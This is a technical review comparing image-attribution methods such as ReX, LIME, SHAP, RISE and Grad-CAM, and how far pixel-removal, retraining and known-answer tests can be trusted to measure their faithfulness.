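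The test is appropriate for someone who wants a small set of pixels that keeps the label under this kind of masking, and ReX is the best tool in it. The result is weaker evidence that ReX's ranking is more faithful in general. A fairer test would use a masking value that none of the methods used while ranking, and would give query-only methods the same number of classifier runs. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which introduces a new SHAP variant, does the latter by giving the perturbation-based methods in its comparison the same sampling budget.

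In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained a network directly to produce attribution maps with high insertion and low deletion scores. With three further optimisation steps per image, its maps for ViT-B/16, a transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, scored 0.649 for insertion and 0.122 for deletion. Both scores were better than those of all eight rival methods, the strongest of which had 0.638 and 0.142. The researchers acknowledge that the two scores are only proxies for explanation quality. They trained on regions instead of single pixels, partly because a method that optimises single pixels could learn to exploit weaknesses of the particular network.

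### A second comparison by the ReX developers

Kelly and Chockler extracted pixel sets from the rankings of ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM on three networks: ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t, another vision transformer. They used ImageNet, VOC and ECSSD. These are the average sizes as shares of the image:

| What the set has to do | ReX | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the label | 4% | 14% | 5% on ResNet50, 61% on Swin_t |
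| Keep the label, be necessary for it and match the original confidence | 53% | 54% | 59% |

ReX again has the smallest sufficient sets, and its lead over LIME is larger than in most rows of the 2026 tables. When the set must also match the original confidence, that lead shrinks to one percentage point, while the set sizes for each tool have a standard deviation of nearly 30 points.

One interpretation is that ReX is better at choosing the first few per cent of the pixels, while the rest of its ranking is no better than LIME's. But the second requirement may also be a poor test of a ranking. The confidence has to match the original to four decimal places, and ReX's procedure often reaches that match by adding low-ranked pixels to lower a confidence that is too high. The size of the final set therefore depends heavily on pixels that no method is designed to rank precisely.

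Grad-CAM's sets are about twelve times as large on Swin_t as on ResNet50. Kelly and Chockler say this is because Grad-CAM's maps depend on the network's architecture. In the 2026 tables, Grad-CAM also did badly on the transformer, where its explanations were larger than those of the near-random KernelSHAP.

Much of this may be due to how Grad-CAM is set up. It normally uses the last convolutional layer, but a standard vision transformer has a convolution only at its input, so the user has to choose another layer. On a ViT-B/32 with ImageNet photographs, Schinagl and colleagues measured a Grad-CAM insertion score of 0.53 and a deletion score of 0.23. Chockler and colleagues measured 0.29 and 0.25 for the same architecture. These scores are not directly comparable, because the two studies used different masking values and only Chockler and colleagues divided by the original confidence, but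 integrated gradients can serve as a reference within each study. Its insertion score was 0.55 in Schinagl and colleagues' test, just above Grad-CAM's, and 0.48 in Chockler and colleagues' test, far above Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM can therefore work much better on this kind of network than the 2026 tables suggest.

### Running times

Chockler and colleagues timed every tool on the same Nvidia A40 graphics processor. Grad-CAM produced its map almost instantly, and the gradient-based methods took about 3 seconds per image. ReX and LIME took about 4 seconds each, and RISE about 10. Before extraction, ReX is no faster than LIME, although the ReX paper calls it the most efficient black-box tool.

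Extracting an explanation takes longer when the ranking is poor. Extraction raised ReX's total time to about 6 seconds and Grad-CAM's from almost nothing to about 4. On a faster processor, Kelly and Chockler needed about 6 seconds per image to compute all their kinds of explanation on ResNet50 or MobileNet, and about 16 on Swin_t.

Times from different studies are hard to compare. Integrated gradients took 0.25 seconds per image in Schinagl and colleagues' test on ViT-B/16, about a twelfth of the time that Chockler and colleagues report for gradient methods. The number of classifier runs depends less on the hardware. LIME uses 1,000 runs, DeepCover 2,000, ReX roughly 2,000 when its search goes smoothly, and RISE 8,000 on ResNet50. If KernelSHAP ran with Captum's default of 25, it used about one eightieth as many runs as ReX.

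Extremal Perturbations, the runner-up in 2020, takes much longer than any of these. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method makes 6,000 calls to the network and takes about 40 seconds per image.

### What independent groups have found

Pihlgren and Främling, Kavak and Wachinger, Schinagl and colleagues, and Trędowicz and colleagues did not help develop DeepCover or ReX, but none of them tested either tool, so their results can be used to check only parts of the two main comparisons. Of these groups, only Pihlgren and Främling tested the formulas of LIME and KernelSHAP, which performed about equally well with the same regions and mutants.

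For SHAP's gradient-based version, the choice of baseline matters greatly. Kavak and Wachinger tested fifteen gradient-based methods on three sets of photographs with ResNet-50 and PVT-v2-B2, a vision transformer. One of them was expected gradients, which uses GradientShap's formula without the added noise. They filled masked pixels with the mean colour of the training images. Several of the methods are integrated gradients with different baselines:

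| Baseline | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.277 | 0.264 |
| Photographs from the dataset (expected gradients) | 0.372 | 0.174 |
| One image of random noise | 0.347 | 0.127 |
| Sixteen images of random noise | 0.458 | 0.090 |

With a black baseline, the two scores are almost equal, so on average the ranking did little better than a random order. With sixteen noise images, the same formula had the best insertion and deletion scores of all fifteen methods. Part of this gain comes from extra computation, since sixteen baselines need sixteen times as many gradient steps as one. But a single noise image also did much better than a black one with the same number of steps. GradientShap's scores in the 2026 tables therefore depend on the baseline images as well as the method, and different images could change its rank.

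The same method can also get very different scores in different studies. Chockler and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.53 and a deletion score of 0.18 for integrated gradients on ResNet50 and ImageNet, while Kavak and Wachinger found almost no difference between its insertion and deletion scores with a black baseline. The studies differ in their masking values, photographs and scaling, so scores shouldn't be compared across studies.

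Trędowicz and colleagues retested Extremal Perturbations on two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16. They removed pixels from the lowest-ranked upwards, so confidence stays high for longer when the ranking is good. On ViT-B/16, Extremal Perturbations scored 55.7 out of 100, in the middle of the ten methods, and their own method scored 68.1. When they kept only the highest-ranked 10% of pixels and filled in the rest from the surroundings, the average confidence in the label was 74% with their method, 51% with integrated gradients and 24% with Extremal Perturbations.

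Their method searches for pixels that preserve the classifier's output, so this test suits it, much as explanation size suits ReX. But Extremal Perturbations also did worse than several methods that don't search for such pixels. So although DeepCover beat Extremal Perturbations in 2020, it might not rank highly among current methods, particularly on transformers.

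## How far pixel-removal tests can be trusted

Pixel-removal tests run the classifier on partly masked images, which look nothing like the photographs it was trained on. If masking a region lowers the confidence, the region may have contained evidence for the label, or the mask itself may have caused the drop. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs got 0.5% of the labels right, compared with 76.68% on the originals. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs masked the same way got 63.53% right. The masked photographs therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the ordinary network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

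### Retraining the classifier

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method under test and replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the mean colour. It then trains a network from scratch on the modified training images and measures its accuracy on the modified test images. Lower accuracy means the ranking is better at identifying the pixels that hold useful information.

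ROAR was first tried on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as these features were replaced, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, the accuracy didn't fall until all 12 had been replaced.

On three large sets of photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) all did worse than a random ordering of the pixels at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which averages a method's maps over noisy copies of the image, didn't help, but squaring the maps before averaging them or taking their variance gave results far better than random.

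Hooker and colleagues did not test LIME, KernelSHAP or RISE. ROAR takes a lot of computation for query-only methods. At ReX's 4 seconds per image, ranking the pixels in ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images would take one graphics processor about two months, before any retraining.

Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because they think it measures something different. Suppose a classifier recognises cows only by their heads, and a faithful map ranks the head first. A new network trained on images with the heads removed can learn to recognise the bodies, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model and that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant evidence is gone. ROAR therefore mostly tests whether a ranking identifies the informative pixels in the data,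 which may not be the pixels the original classifier uses.

### Masks that give away the label

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the network can learn from the shape of the mask. Suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution method ranks the object's pixels first, so ROAR masks the left side of some images and the right side of others. The new network can infer the answer from the mask's position, so its accuracy doesn't fall.

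Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this leak using mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Write C for the label, M for the mask and x′ for the masked image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels give about the label once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask alone gives about the label. The third would cancel the second if the mask were hard to detect in the image, but it is zero when the mask is plainly visible, as when all removed pixels have the same colour.

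Rong and colleagues tested how much the masks reveal by training a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, compared with 85% for a network given the complete images.

ROAD (Remove and Debias) fills in the removed pixels so that the mask is harder to detect. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. If the neighbours are missing too, the program solves for all the missing values together.

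The new filling made the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight gradient-based methods twice, once by removing each map's highest-ranked pixels first and once by removing its lowest-ranked pixels first. With a fixed colour and retraining, the rank correlation between the two results was −0.01. With the new filling, it was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Retraining also made little difference with the new filling. The results with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the lowest-ranked were. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time per method from over an hour to about half a minute.

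The filling also changed which method ranked first. When the most important pixels were removed first and filled with a fixed colour, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients ranked last among the four variants of integrated gradients. With the new filling, it ranked first whether removal began with the most or the least important pixels. The mask leak may therefore partly explain Hooker and colleagues' negative result for SmoothGrad, although they used different images.

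*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD persistently favour blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing one method's maps improved their ROAR results to the level of Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations. In the same test, removing pixels selected by integrated gradients or DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, did not reduce the networks' accuracy until 70% of all pixels were gone.

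The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are so similar. Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbours on CIFAR-10, so a network can largely reconstruct a single missing pixel from those around it, but not a whole missing patch. Ordinary deletion with a fixed colour has the opposite bias, because scattered masking disrupts a network that wasn't trained on it more than patch masking does. A comparison between GradientShap's scattered scores and Grad-CAM's smooth ones could therefore favour either method, depending on the test.

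F-Fidelity, proposed in 2024, is a compromise between retraining for every method and not retraining at all. It fine-tunes the classifier once on randomly masked images, then uses it to test every attribution method. Random masks don't depend on any attribution map, so the classifier can't learn to infer the label from their shape. F-Fidelity takes far less computation than ROAR, but it still tests a modified classifier, which may use different pixels from the original.

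### Masking value and order of removal

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ran the same comparison of attribution methods in 40 ways, combining five masking values, four region sizes and two versions of ResNet50. The masking values were the mean colour, a colour from the same image, patches of other photographs, a simple fill from the surrounding pixels, and content generated by a diffusion model.

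The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the methods when the pixels rated most important were removed first, and 23 when those rated least important were removed first. Three of the methods illustrate how much the results can vary, including saliency, which is the plain gradient, and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer.

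| Place | Other photographs, from the top | Other photographs, from the bottom | Diffusion model, from the top | Diffusion model, from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Saliency |

Integrated gradients falls from first to last in the ranking when either the masking value or the order of removal changes, but returns to first when both change. Blücher and colleagues point out that a researcher could make almost any method rank first by choosing the right set-up.

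Much of the disagreement between pixel-removal tests has been traced to R, the area under the confidence curve when regions are removed in random order. An R of 0.1 means that masking destroys the prediction almost immediately, even in random order. The usual deletion test removes the highest-ranked regions first, and a good ranking can beat a random one by at most R because its score cannot fall below zero. Removing the lowest-ranked regions first is the insertion test in reverse, and there the advantage is at most 1 − R because the score cannot exceed 1. Harsh masking, which gives a low R, therefore limits how well the deletion test can separate methods, while mild masking limits the insertion test.

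Their fix is to add the two gains over a random order. If I is the insertion score and D the deletion score, both with the same masking value, then

(I − R) + (R − D) = I − D

R cancels out, and a random ranking always scores zero on average. With this combined score, the 40 set-ups produced just seven different rankings of the methods, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom.

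Shapley values scored highest, at 0.47, when computed with 25 regions per image and enough samples for the values to stabilize. LRP scored 0.35 and integrated gradients 0.23. This result supports the view that KernelSHAP's near-random results in the 2026 comparison came from its settings, although regions this large favor a method that scores regions directly. Using the same masking value in the method and the test also raised the Shapley score. With a different value in the method, it was 0.40, which was still the highest.

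Applying the same subtraction to Chockler and colleagues' 2026 results gives ReX the highest combined score in six of the twelve comparisons, including all four on ResNet50. LIME scores highest in all four on the vision transformer, and NoiseTunnel, an averaged form of integrated gradients, scores highest in the other two. ReX's lead on convolutional networks therefore mostly holds when deletion counts as much as insertion.

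### Do the metrics agree with each other?

Metrics that all measure faithfulness should rank attribution methods in a similar order. Tomsett and colleagues tested this in 2020 and found agreement that Rong and colleagues call alarmingly low. According to Gevaert and colleagues, the scores in that study depended heavily on whether zeros or random noise replaced the pixels, and on whether the highest- or lowest-ranked pixels were removed first. Gevaert and colleagues tested more metrics and confirmed that the metrics seem to measure different properties. They also found that results on one dataset may not carry over to another. They delete only the first 15% of the pixels because the image becomes less natural with every step.

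Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared 14 metrics, six of them for faithfulness, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*. They applied the metrics to nine attribution methods, including RISE, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, and to three dummy maps that ignore the classifier: random noise, an edge filter and a bright spot in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one.

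No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three dummy maps near the bottom. Deletion ranked the random map highly on ResNet-50. Another metric, which checks whether confidence rises steadily as pixels are added, ranked the central spot best on one dataset and worst on another. No two faithfulness metrics agreed significantly across all the networks and datasets.

The random map's high ranking is the clearest failure. A central spot could deserve to beat a poor attribution method, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and edges often carry information. A random map contains no information, so any metric that ranks it highly is measuring something other than knowledge of the classifier. The cause is probably scattered masking, as with KernelSHAP's near-random order.

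Stassin and colleagues also repeated the faithfulness tests, replacing removed pixels with black, white and two kinds of random values. When single pixels were deleted, the resulting rankings of methods sometimes had correlations below 0.2. A version that removes square patches was much more stable, with correlations above 0.85 throughout. But this version also ranked the random map highly on ResNet-50, so a test can give stable results that are wrong. Consistency is also the main evidence for Blücher and colleagues' combined score, so the same caution applies there, although a random map does score zero on it.

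### Is a low deletion score desirable?

Chockler and colleagues argue that deletion is a poor measure even when the masking works as intended. They say that preferring low deletion scores assumes that an image has only one explanation, or that the tool finds only one. After that explanation's pixels are removed, the classifier's confidence stays low only if the remaining removals break up all the other evidence, so those removals have to be close to random. A map that also shows the other explanations would get a higher, and so worse, score. Their starfish image, which has four sufficient patches, scores 0.32, while a bison image whose map has a single peak scores 0.10.

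The two photographs show that deletion scores shouldn't be compared between images, since redundant evidence raises the score whichever map guides the masking. But this redundancy affects every method tested on the same starfish photograph, so it doesn't by itself make comparing methods unfair.

Whether a map scores better by leaving out explanations depends on how easily masking destroys them. Suppose an image has four patches, each covering 1% of it, and any one of them is enough for the classifier to predict the label. The table shows what share of the image must be masked before the classifier stops predicting the label, ignoring chance variation.

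| Order of masking | A patch fails when 1% of it is masked | A patch fails when a third of it is masked |
|---|---|---|
| All four patches, one after another | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| One patch, then all other pixels at random | 2.0% | 34% |
| All pixels at random | 1.0% | 33% |

If the slightest damage ruins a patch, Chockler and colleagues are right that the map showing only one patch does better than the map showing all four, and that a random order does better than both. If the patches are more robust, the map showing all four is about ten times better. ResNet50 seems closer to the second case, since it typically needed about two thirds of the pixels in KernelSHAP's near-random order to recover its label.

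ReX's high deletion scores therefore probably do not come from showing too many explanations. They may instead reflect a weakness of the map, since ReX's default search tends to follow one sufficient set and drop the others. The test itself could also be at fault if the scattered black pixels of a near-random order disturb the network in ways unrelated to the evidence they cover. Repeating the test with larger regions and a milder masking value would help distinguish these possible causes.

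Deletion is worth keeping in some form because insertion cannot test necessity. Testing whether a classifier would still answer "cow" without the grass requires masking the grass and leaving the rest of the photograph visible. For this purpose, the share of the image that must be masked before the label changes is easier to interpret than the area under a curve, and it is the counterpart of explanation size. Either measure needs a random order as a control and should be compared only between methods on the same images.

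### Training a method on the test

If insertion and deletion measured faithfulness perfectly, the best attribution method would be the one that optimised them. Møller and colleagues built a method to optimise them, Ra-NEM. It trains a second network that takes the classifier's internal values and outputs a ranking of the pixels. At each training step, the program picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with black, a blur or noise. It then adjusts the second network, but not the classifier, so that the classifier's confidence in the original label rises.

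Møller and colleagues state that insertion and deletion are equivalent if both use the same masking value. However, their deletion formula removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, so it is insertion run backwards. The equivalence doesn't extend to the usual deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first.

Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, Ra-NEM's insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. Ra-NEM took 0.004 seconds per image, while RISE took almost 13. It scored highest on ResNet50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, but came fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. It also did well on a test of necessity. On ResNet50, masking the top 17% of its ranking was enough on average to change the label, compared with 24% for RISE.

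Ra-NEM's lead depends on the masking value. On ConvNeXt, it beat RISE by 0.20 when the removed pixels were blacked out and by 0.06 when they were blurred. Ra-NEM had trained on black, blur and noise masking, so these tests don't show how it would do with a masking value it had never seen. Its maps changed when Møller and colleagues scrambled the classifier's weights, so it hasn't merely learned to outline objects.

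*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) shows that optimising for the test can go badly wrong. For each image, its method, EQO, adjusts five nested masks that replace between 10% and 90% of the image. It uses the gradient to make the classifier's output for the label as high as possible, then averages the masks to produce the attribution map. On ResNet50 and ImageNet, these maps had an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best of eleven existing methods.

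The maps were fragmented and noisy, and two further tests suggest that they don't describe how the network classified the photograph. In the first, Zhang and McMillan ran the optimisation on completely black images, which contain no evidence for any label. The convolutional networks still gave the resulting patterns the requested label in at least 93% of cases.

In the second test, Zhang and McMillan took the channels (feature maps) in the network's last block that mattered most for the original photograph and switched them off one at a time until the confidence had fallen by half. They then measured the insertion score again with these channels off and divided it by the original score. The result, ρ, is the share of the score that doesn't depend on the channels behind the original decision.

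| | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.642 | 0.82 |
| EQO with strict ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.469 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.424 | 0.43 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.355 | 0.38 |

With ResNet50 on ImageNet, EQO kept about four fifths of its insertion score when the channels that had supported the original decision were switched off, compared with about two fifths for the other methods. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any method's score. Zhang and McMillan call this effect pathway rerouting, meaning that the pixels in EQO's maps do produce the label, but largely through parts of the network that the original decision did not depend on.

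Their remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any optimisation step that would push a value inside the network further from its value on the original photograph. Its strict version cut the success rate on black images to 0.1% and lowered ρ to the level of ordinary methods, but it also lost most of EQO's lead in insertion.

EQO had the worst deletion score of any method on ResNet50, so the ordinary deletion test did give some sign of the problem. The combined score would have hidden it, because EQO gains much more in insertion than it loses in deletion. This is another reason to report deletion separately. A score can therefore be consistent across masking values and still rank a misleading map first.

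The internal test has limits too. Switching channels off creates unnatural states inside the network, and no value of ρ marks where a map becomes unfaithful. On a vision transformer, a version of the test that masks image patches produced scores of 0.45 for EQO and 0.46 and 0.47 for two established methods, which are too close to distinguish them. The black-image test still showed a clear difference, with a success rate of 99.5% for EQO and 0.1% with ClipGrad.

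Zhang and McMillan did not test LIME, SHAP, DeepCover or ReX. ReX also selects pixels by whether they keep the label, so it could in principle find pixels that produce the label for a different reason than the full photograph does, like the patch of a tennis player's shorts that ResNet50 labelled "racket". But ReX can only show or hide rectangles of the photograph, so it has far less freedom than an optimiser that adjusts the masking of every pixel. RISE, which like ReX only queries the classifier, had the lowest ρ of the eight existing methods compared on ResNet50.

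## Tests with a known right answer

In a pixel-removal test, researchers have to infer what a classifier uses from its response to damaged images. They can avoid this by designing tests in which they already know which parts of the image matter or which parts don't. Some researchers paste the evidence for a label into a photograph, some cover part of a photograph with a patch that contains no evidence, and some change the network so that part of the image cannot affect its output. Even if an attribution method's map looks convincing, the method is wrong if it ranks pixels highly when they cannot have mattered.

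### Intersection over union

The usual measure of overlap between a planted object and the highest-ranked pixels is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both sets) / (pixels in at least one of the sets)

Suppose a pasted object covers 3,000 pixels, and 2,000 of a method's 3,000 highest-ranked pixels lie on it. The intersection is 2,000 pixels and the union is 3,000 + 3,000 − 2,000 = 4,000, so the IoU is 0.5. For two sets of equal size, an IoU of 0.5 means that two thirds of the pixels in each set are also in the other, and an IoU of 0.7 means that 82% are.

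IoU also penalises omissions. If the method returned only the 2,000 correct pixels, the IoU would be 2,000/3,000, or 0.67.

### A red panda in 1,000 photographs

Sun and colleagues cut part of a red panda out of a photograph and pasted it into randomly chosen others. The resulting benchmark has 1,000 images, all of which VGG16 and MobileNet label "red panda". They argue that the explanation for this label must lie within the pasted pixels. For each tool, they compared the pasted area with the highest-ranked pixels, varying the number of pixels from 1% to 100% of the image. Chockler and colleagues later ran CET, the 2021 forerunner of ReX, on the same images. The table shows how often each tool reached a given overlap:

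| Tool | IoU of at least 0.5 | At least 0.6 | At least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCover (SFL) | 76.7% | 54.9% | 9.8% |
| CET (causal responsibility) | 72.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Extremal Perturbations | 70.7% | 21.5% | 2.2% |
| RISE | 55.8% | 42.9% | 25.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A random order would score close to zero in every column. The expected IoU between any number of random pixels and the panda cannot exceed the share of the image that the panda covers, so a random order could average 0.5 only if the panda filled at least half the image. The first four tools therefore find the panda. CET's lead over Extremal Perturbations is small enough to be chance on 1,000 images. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021), the conference version of the CET paper, compares more tools and ranks the responsibility method a "very close" third.

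LIME and SHAP are missing from the table, although Sun and colleagues included both in their pixel-removal tests. The benchmark therefore doesn't directly show whether SFL or causal responsibility finds planted evidence better than LIME or SHAP.

At an IoU of 0.7, RISE does best and DeepCover drops to 9.8%. Sun and colleagues conclude that RISE locates the panda more precisely when it does find it. This is probably because RISE's smooth maps fill the whole animal, while DeepCover uses noisy counts to score each pixel separately, which leaves gaps.

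But highlighting the whole animal is correct only if the classifier uses all of it. Suppose it uses only the face, which makes up half of the pasted area. A perfectly faithful ranking puts the face first and need not put the rest of the panda above the background. Its IoU then peaks at about 0.5, while a map that highlights the entire panda can reach 1. The stricter thresholds may therefore favor plausible maps over faithful ones.

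The panda may also be only part of the cause of the new label. Pasting it in presumably changed the label of nearly every photograph, so it is necessary for the new label, but it may not be sufficient, because leaves or branches in the background could have helped. Running the classifier on the pasted pixels alone, with everything else masked, would show whether the panda is sufficient in each image. For images where it is, the share of the top-ranked pixels that lie on the panda would be a fairer measure than IoU, which penalises a method for leaving out parts of the panda that the classifier doesn't use.

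### A hidden trigger

A Trojaned network behaves normally until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the image. An attacker has trained the network to respond to the trigger, so the cause of its output is less doubtful than with the panda. Sun and colleagues ran DeepCover on a Trojaned version of the face-recognition network VGG Face. The trigger was a square in the lower right corner of the image.

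The 8% of pixels that DeepCover ranked highest had an average IoU of 0.6 with the trigger, and the IoU was at least 0.5 for 80% of the triggers. If the trigger also covers 8% of the image, a random 8% of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.04. DeepCover can therefore locate a backdoor using only the network's outputs. But Sun and colleagues report no other tool's results on this test, so the test doesn't show that SFL is better than LIME or SHAP.

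The sufficient sets that DeepCover extracted contained only a small part of each trigger, so the network may need less of a trigger than the attacker planted.

### Patches that contain no evidence

The "Photobombing" images test the opposite case, where some pixels should not matter. A patch covers part of the object, and a good explanation should not highlight the patch.

In 2021, more than 60% of CET's explanations did not touch the patch at all, almost 20 percentage points more than for RISE, which came second. DeepCover's explanations were smaller than RISE's but overlapped the patch much more. Scattered pixels would explain this overlap. If even 50 of an explanation's pixels fell at random, there would be only a 1.5% chance that they all missed a patch covering 8% of the image. *Explanations for Occluded Images* says that the responsibility tool's explanations overlapped the patch more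 than RISE's, which contradicts its own figure of more than 60%. The statement is probably a slip made when the tools were renamed.

Chockler and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with LIME and SHAP included, measuring what share of each explanation lay outside the patch:

| Classifier | ReX | LIME | KernelSHAP | GradientShap | RISE | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 97.4% | 89.2% | 91.9% | 85.3% | 88.0% | 85.1% |
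| ViT | 95.5% | 88.9% | 91.9% | 88.0% | 89.2% | 92.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 97.5% | 89.5% | 91.8% | 85.0% | 90.2% | 87.0% |

These percentages are hard to interpret without the score of a random ranking. If the patch covers a share q of the image, a random set of pixels of any size has on average a share 1 − q outside it. KernelSHAP's results offer a way to estimate q, because its insertion and deletion scores in the same study looked like those of a random order. Its share outside the patch also hardly changes between the three networks, as a random ranking's would, although its explanations cover 66% of the image on ResNet50 and only 38% on ConvNeXt. The patches therefore probably cover about 8% of the image, and a random ranking would score about 92%.

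By this estimate, ReX is the only tool that clearly beats chance. On ResNet50, 2.6% of its explanation lies in the patch, about a third of the share expected by chance. LIME, GradientShap and RISE do worse than chance on all three networks.

This doesn't make their rankings worse than random ones overall, because the patches cover part of the object, where useful maps concentrate. Suppose the object, including its hidden part, takes up 40% of the image and contains the whole patch, which takes up 8% of the image. A map spread evenly over the object would have 20% of its pixels in the patch and score only 80%, even though it found the object. Including the patch is still an error, and coarse regions make it more likely because a region that crosses the patch's edge gets a single score for both sides.

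Avoiding the patch is weak evidence that a heat map is accurate, because a map that highlighted only empty sky would avoid it too. The 2026 test is stronger because it uses extracted pixel sets, which must be enough for the classifier to return the original label. ReX's sets do this with few pixels from the patch, which is good evidence that it ranks pixels more precisely than the other methods on these images.

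The colour of the patch could make the test too easy. The 2026 patches are black, so if a tool also masks with black, hiding part of the patch doesn't change the image. The tool can then give the patch a low score regardless of how the classifier works. *Explanations for Occluded Images* partly addresses this concern by testing masking colours from black to white. The average overlap between the responsibility tool's explanations and the patches varied by less than 4%.

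### Exact answers for tiny images

On a very small image, a computer can find the smallest sufficient set by trying every mask. *Explanations for Occluded Images* reports that the responsibility tool's explanations were optimal in more than 96% of cases on images of 4 by 4 pixels.

Testing on 4 by 4 images is the most direct check of the approximation behind ReX, but it is weak evidence about photographs. The search gets from a 4 by 4 image to single pixels in two even cuts, compared with about seven for a photograph, so it has few chances to drop the right region too early.

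### Networks with cut connections

Another way to know the answer is to combine several photographs into one image. In the grid pointing game, four photographs of different classes form a 2 by 2 grid, and the attribution method explains one of the four labels. Its score is the share of all positive attribution that falls on the photograph with that label, so a uniform map scores 1/4.

However, the right photograph may not be the only one that affects the network's output. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, fur on the second dog may contribute to the output for the first breed. A map that highlights both dogs would then be faithful but score poorly. Rao, Böhle and Schiele avoid this problem in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) with a test called DiFull. They pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give each its own output, so the other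 three cannot affect it. They also put a second photograph of the target class in the opposite corner. A method that highlights this photograph has found an object of the right class, but one that did not affect the output being explained.

On VGG11 and ResNet18, the results depended strongly on how each method works:

- Integrated gradients and other methods that follow the gradient back to the image were almost perfect, because the gradient is exactly zero for a disconnected photograph.
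- Occlusion, which slides a small mask across the image, also did well, because masking a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output.
- Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the target class. It averages the gradient over the whole grid before weighting the feature maps, which loses the information about which photograph mattered.
- RISE located the right photograph in about half of the images and produced noisy maps for the rest.

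RISE's poor result has two likely causes. Rao and colleagues point to the random masks, since a disconnected pixel gets credit whenever it shares a mask with pixels that matter. They used 1,000 masks, an eighth of the number that RISE's developers used. But more masks would not remove the problem entirely, because RISE gives even an irrelevant pixel the classifier's average output. If that average counts as positive attribution, RISE cannot get close to a perfect score even when its ranking is correct.

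DiFull has not been run on LIME, SHAP, SFL or causal responsibility in this study, but the results can be predicted from their formulas. A disconnected region never changes the output, so its exact Shapley value, its coefficient in LIME's linear model without the ridge penalty, and its responsibility are all zero. Any credit it received would come from sampling error or from regions that cross the border between photographs. DiFull would therefore be a useful test of how many mutants these methods need.

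Passing DiFull is only a minimum requirement. Integrated gradients did almost perfectly on it, but on the ordinary grid its positive scores were nearly as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. Blurring its maps fixed much of this. On VGG11, integrated gradients with a wide blur located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull also cannot show whether a method highlights the correct pixels within the right photograph.

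### Mosaics with LIME and SHAP

In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), Fresz, Loercher and Huber tested LIME and KernelSHAP on unmodified networks, using similar mosaics. Each mosaic has two photographs of the target class and two of other classes. Their main measure, precision, is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target photographs, so a random map scores 0.5.

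Across 10,000 ImageNet mosaics, LIME had the highest average precision of eight methods on ResNet50, though its results varied the most. On VGG11, Grad-CAM came first and LIME fifth. KernelSHAP was close behind the leader on both networks. Fresz and colleagues recommend KernelSHAP and LRP overall, because both also did comparatively well on measures that include negative attribution.

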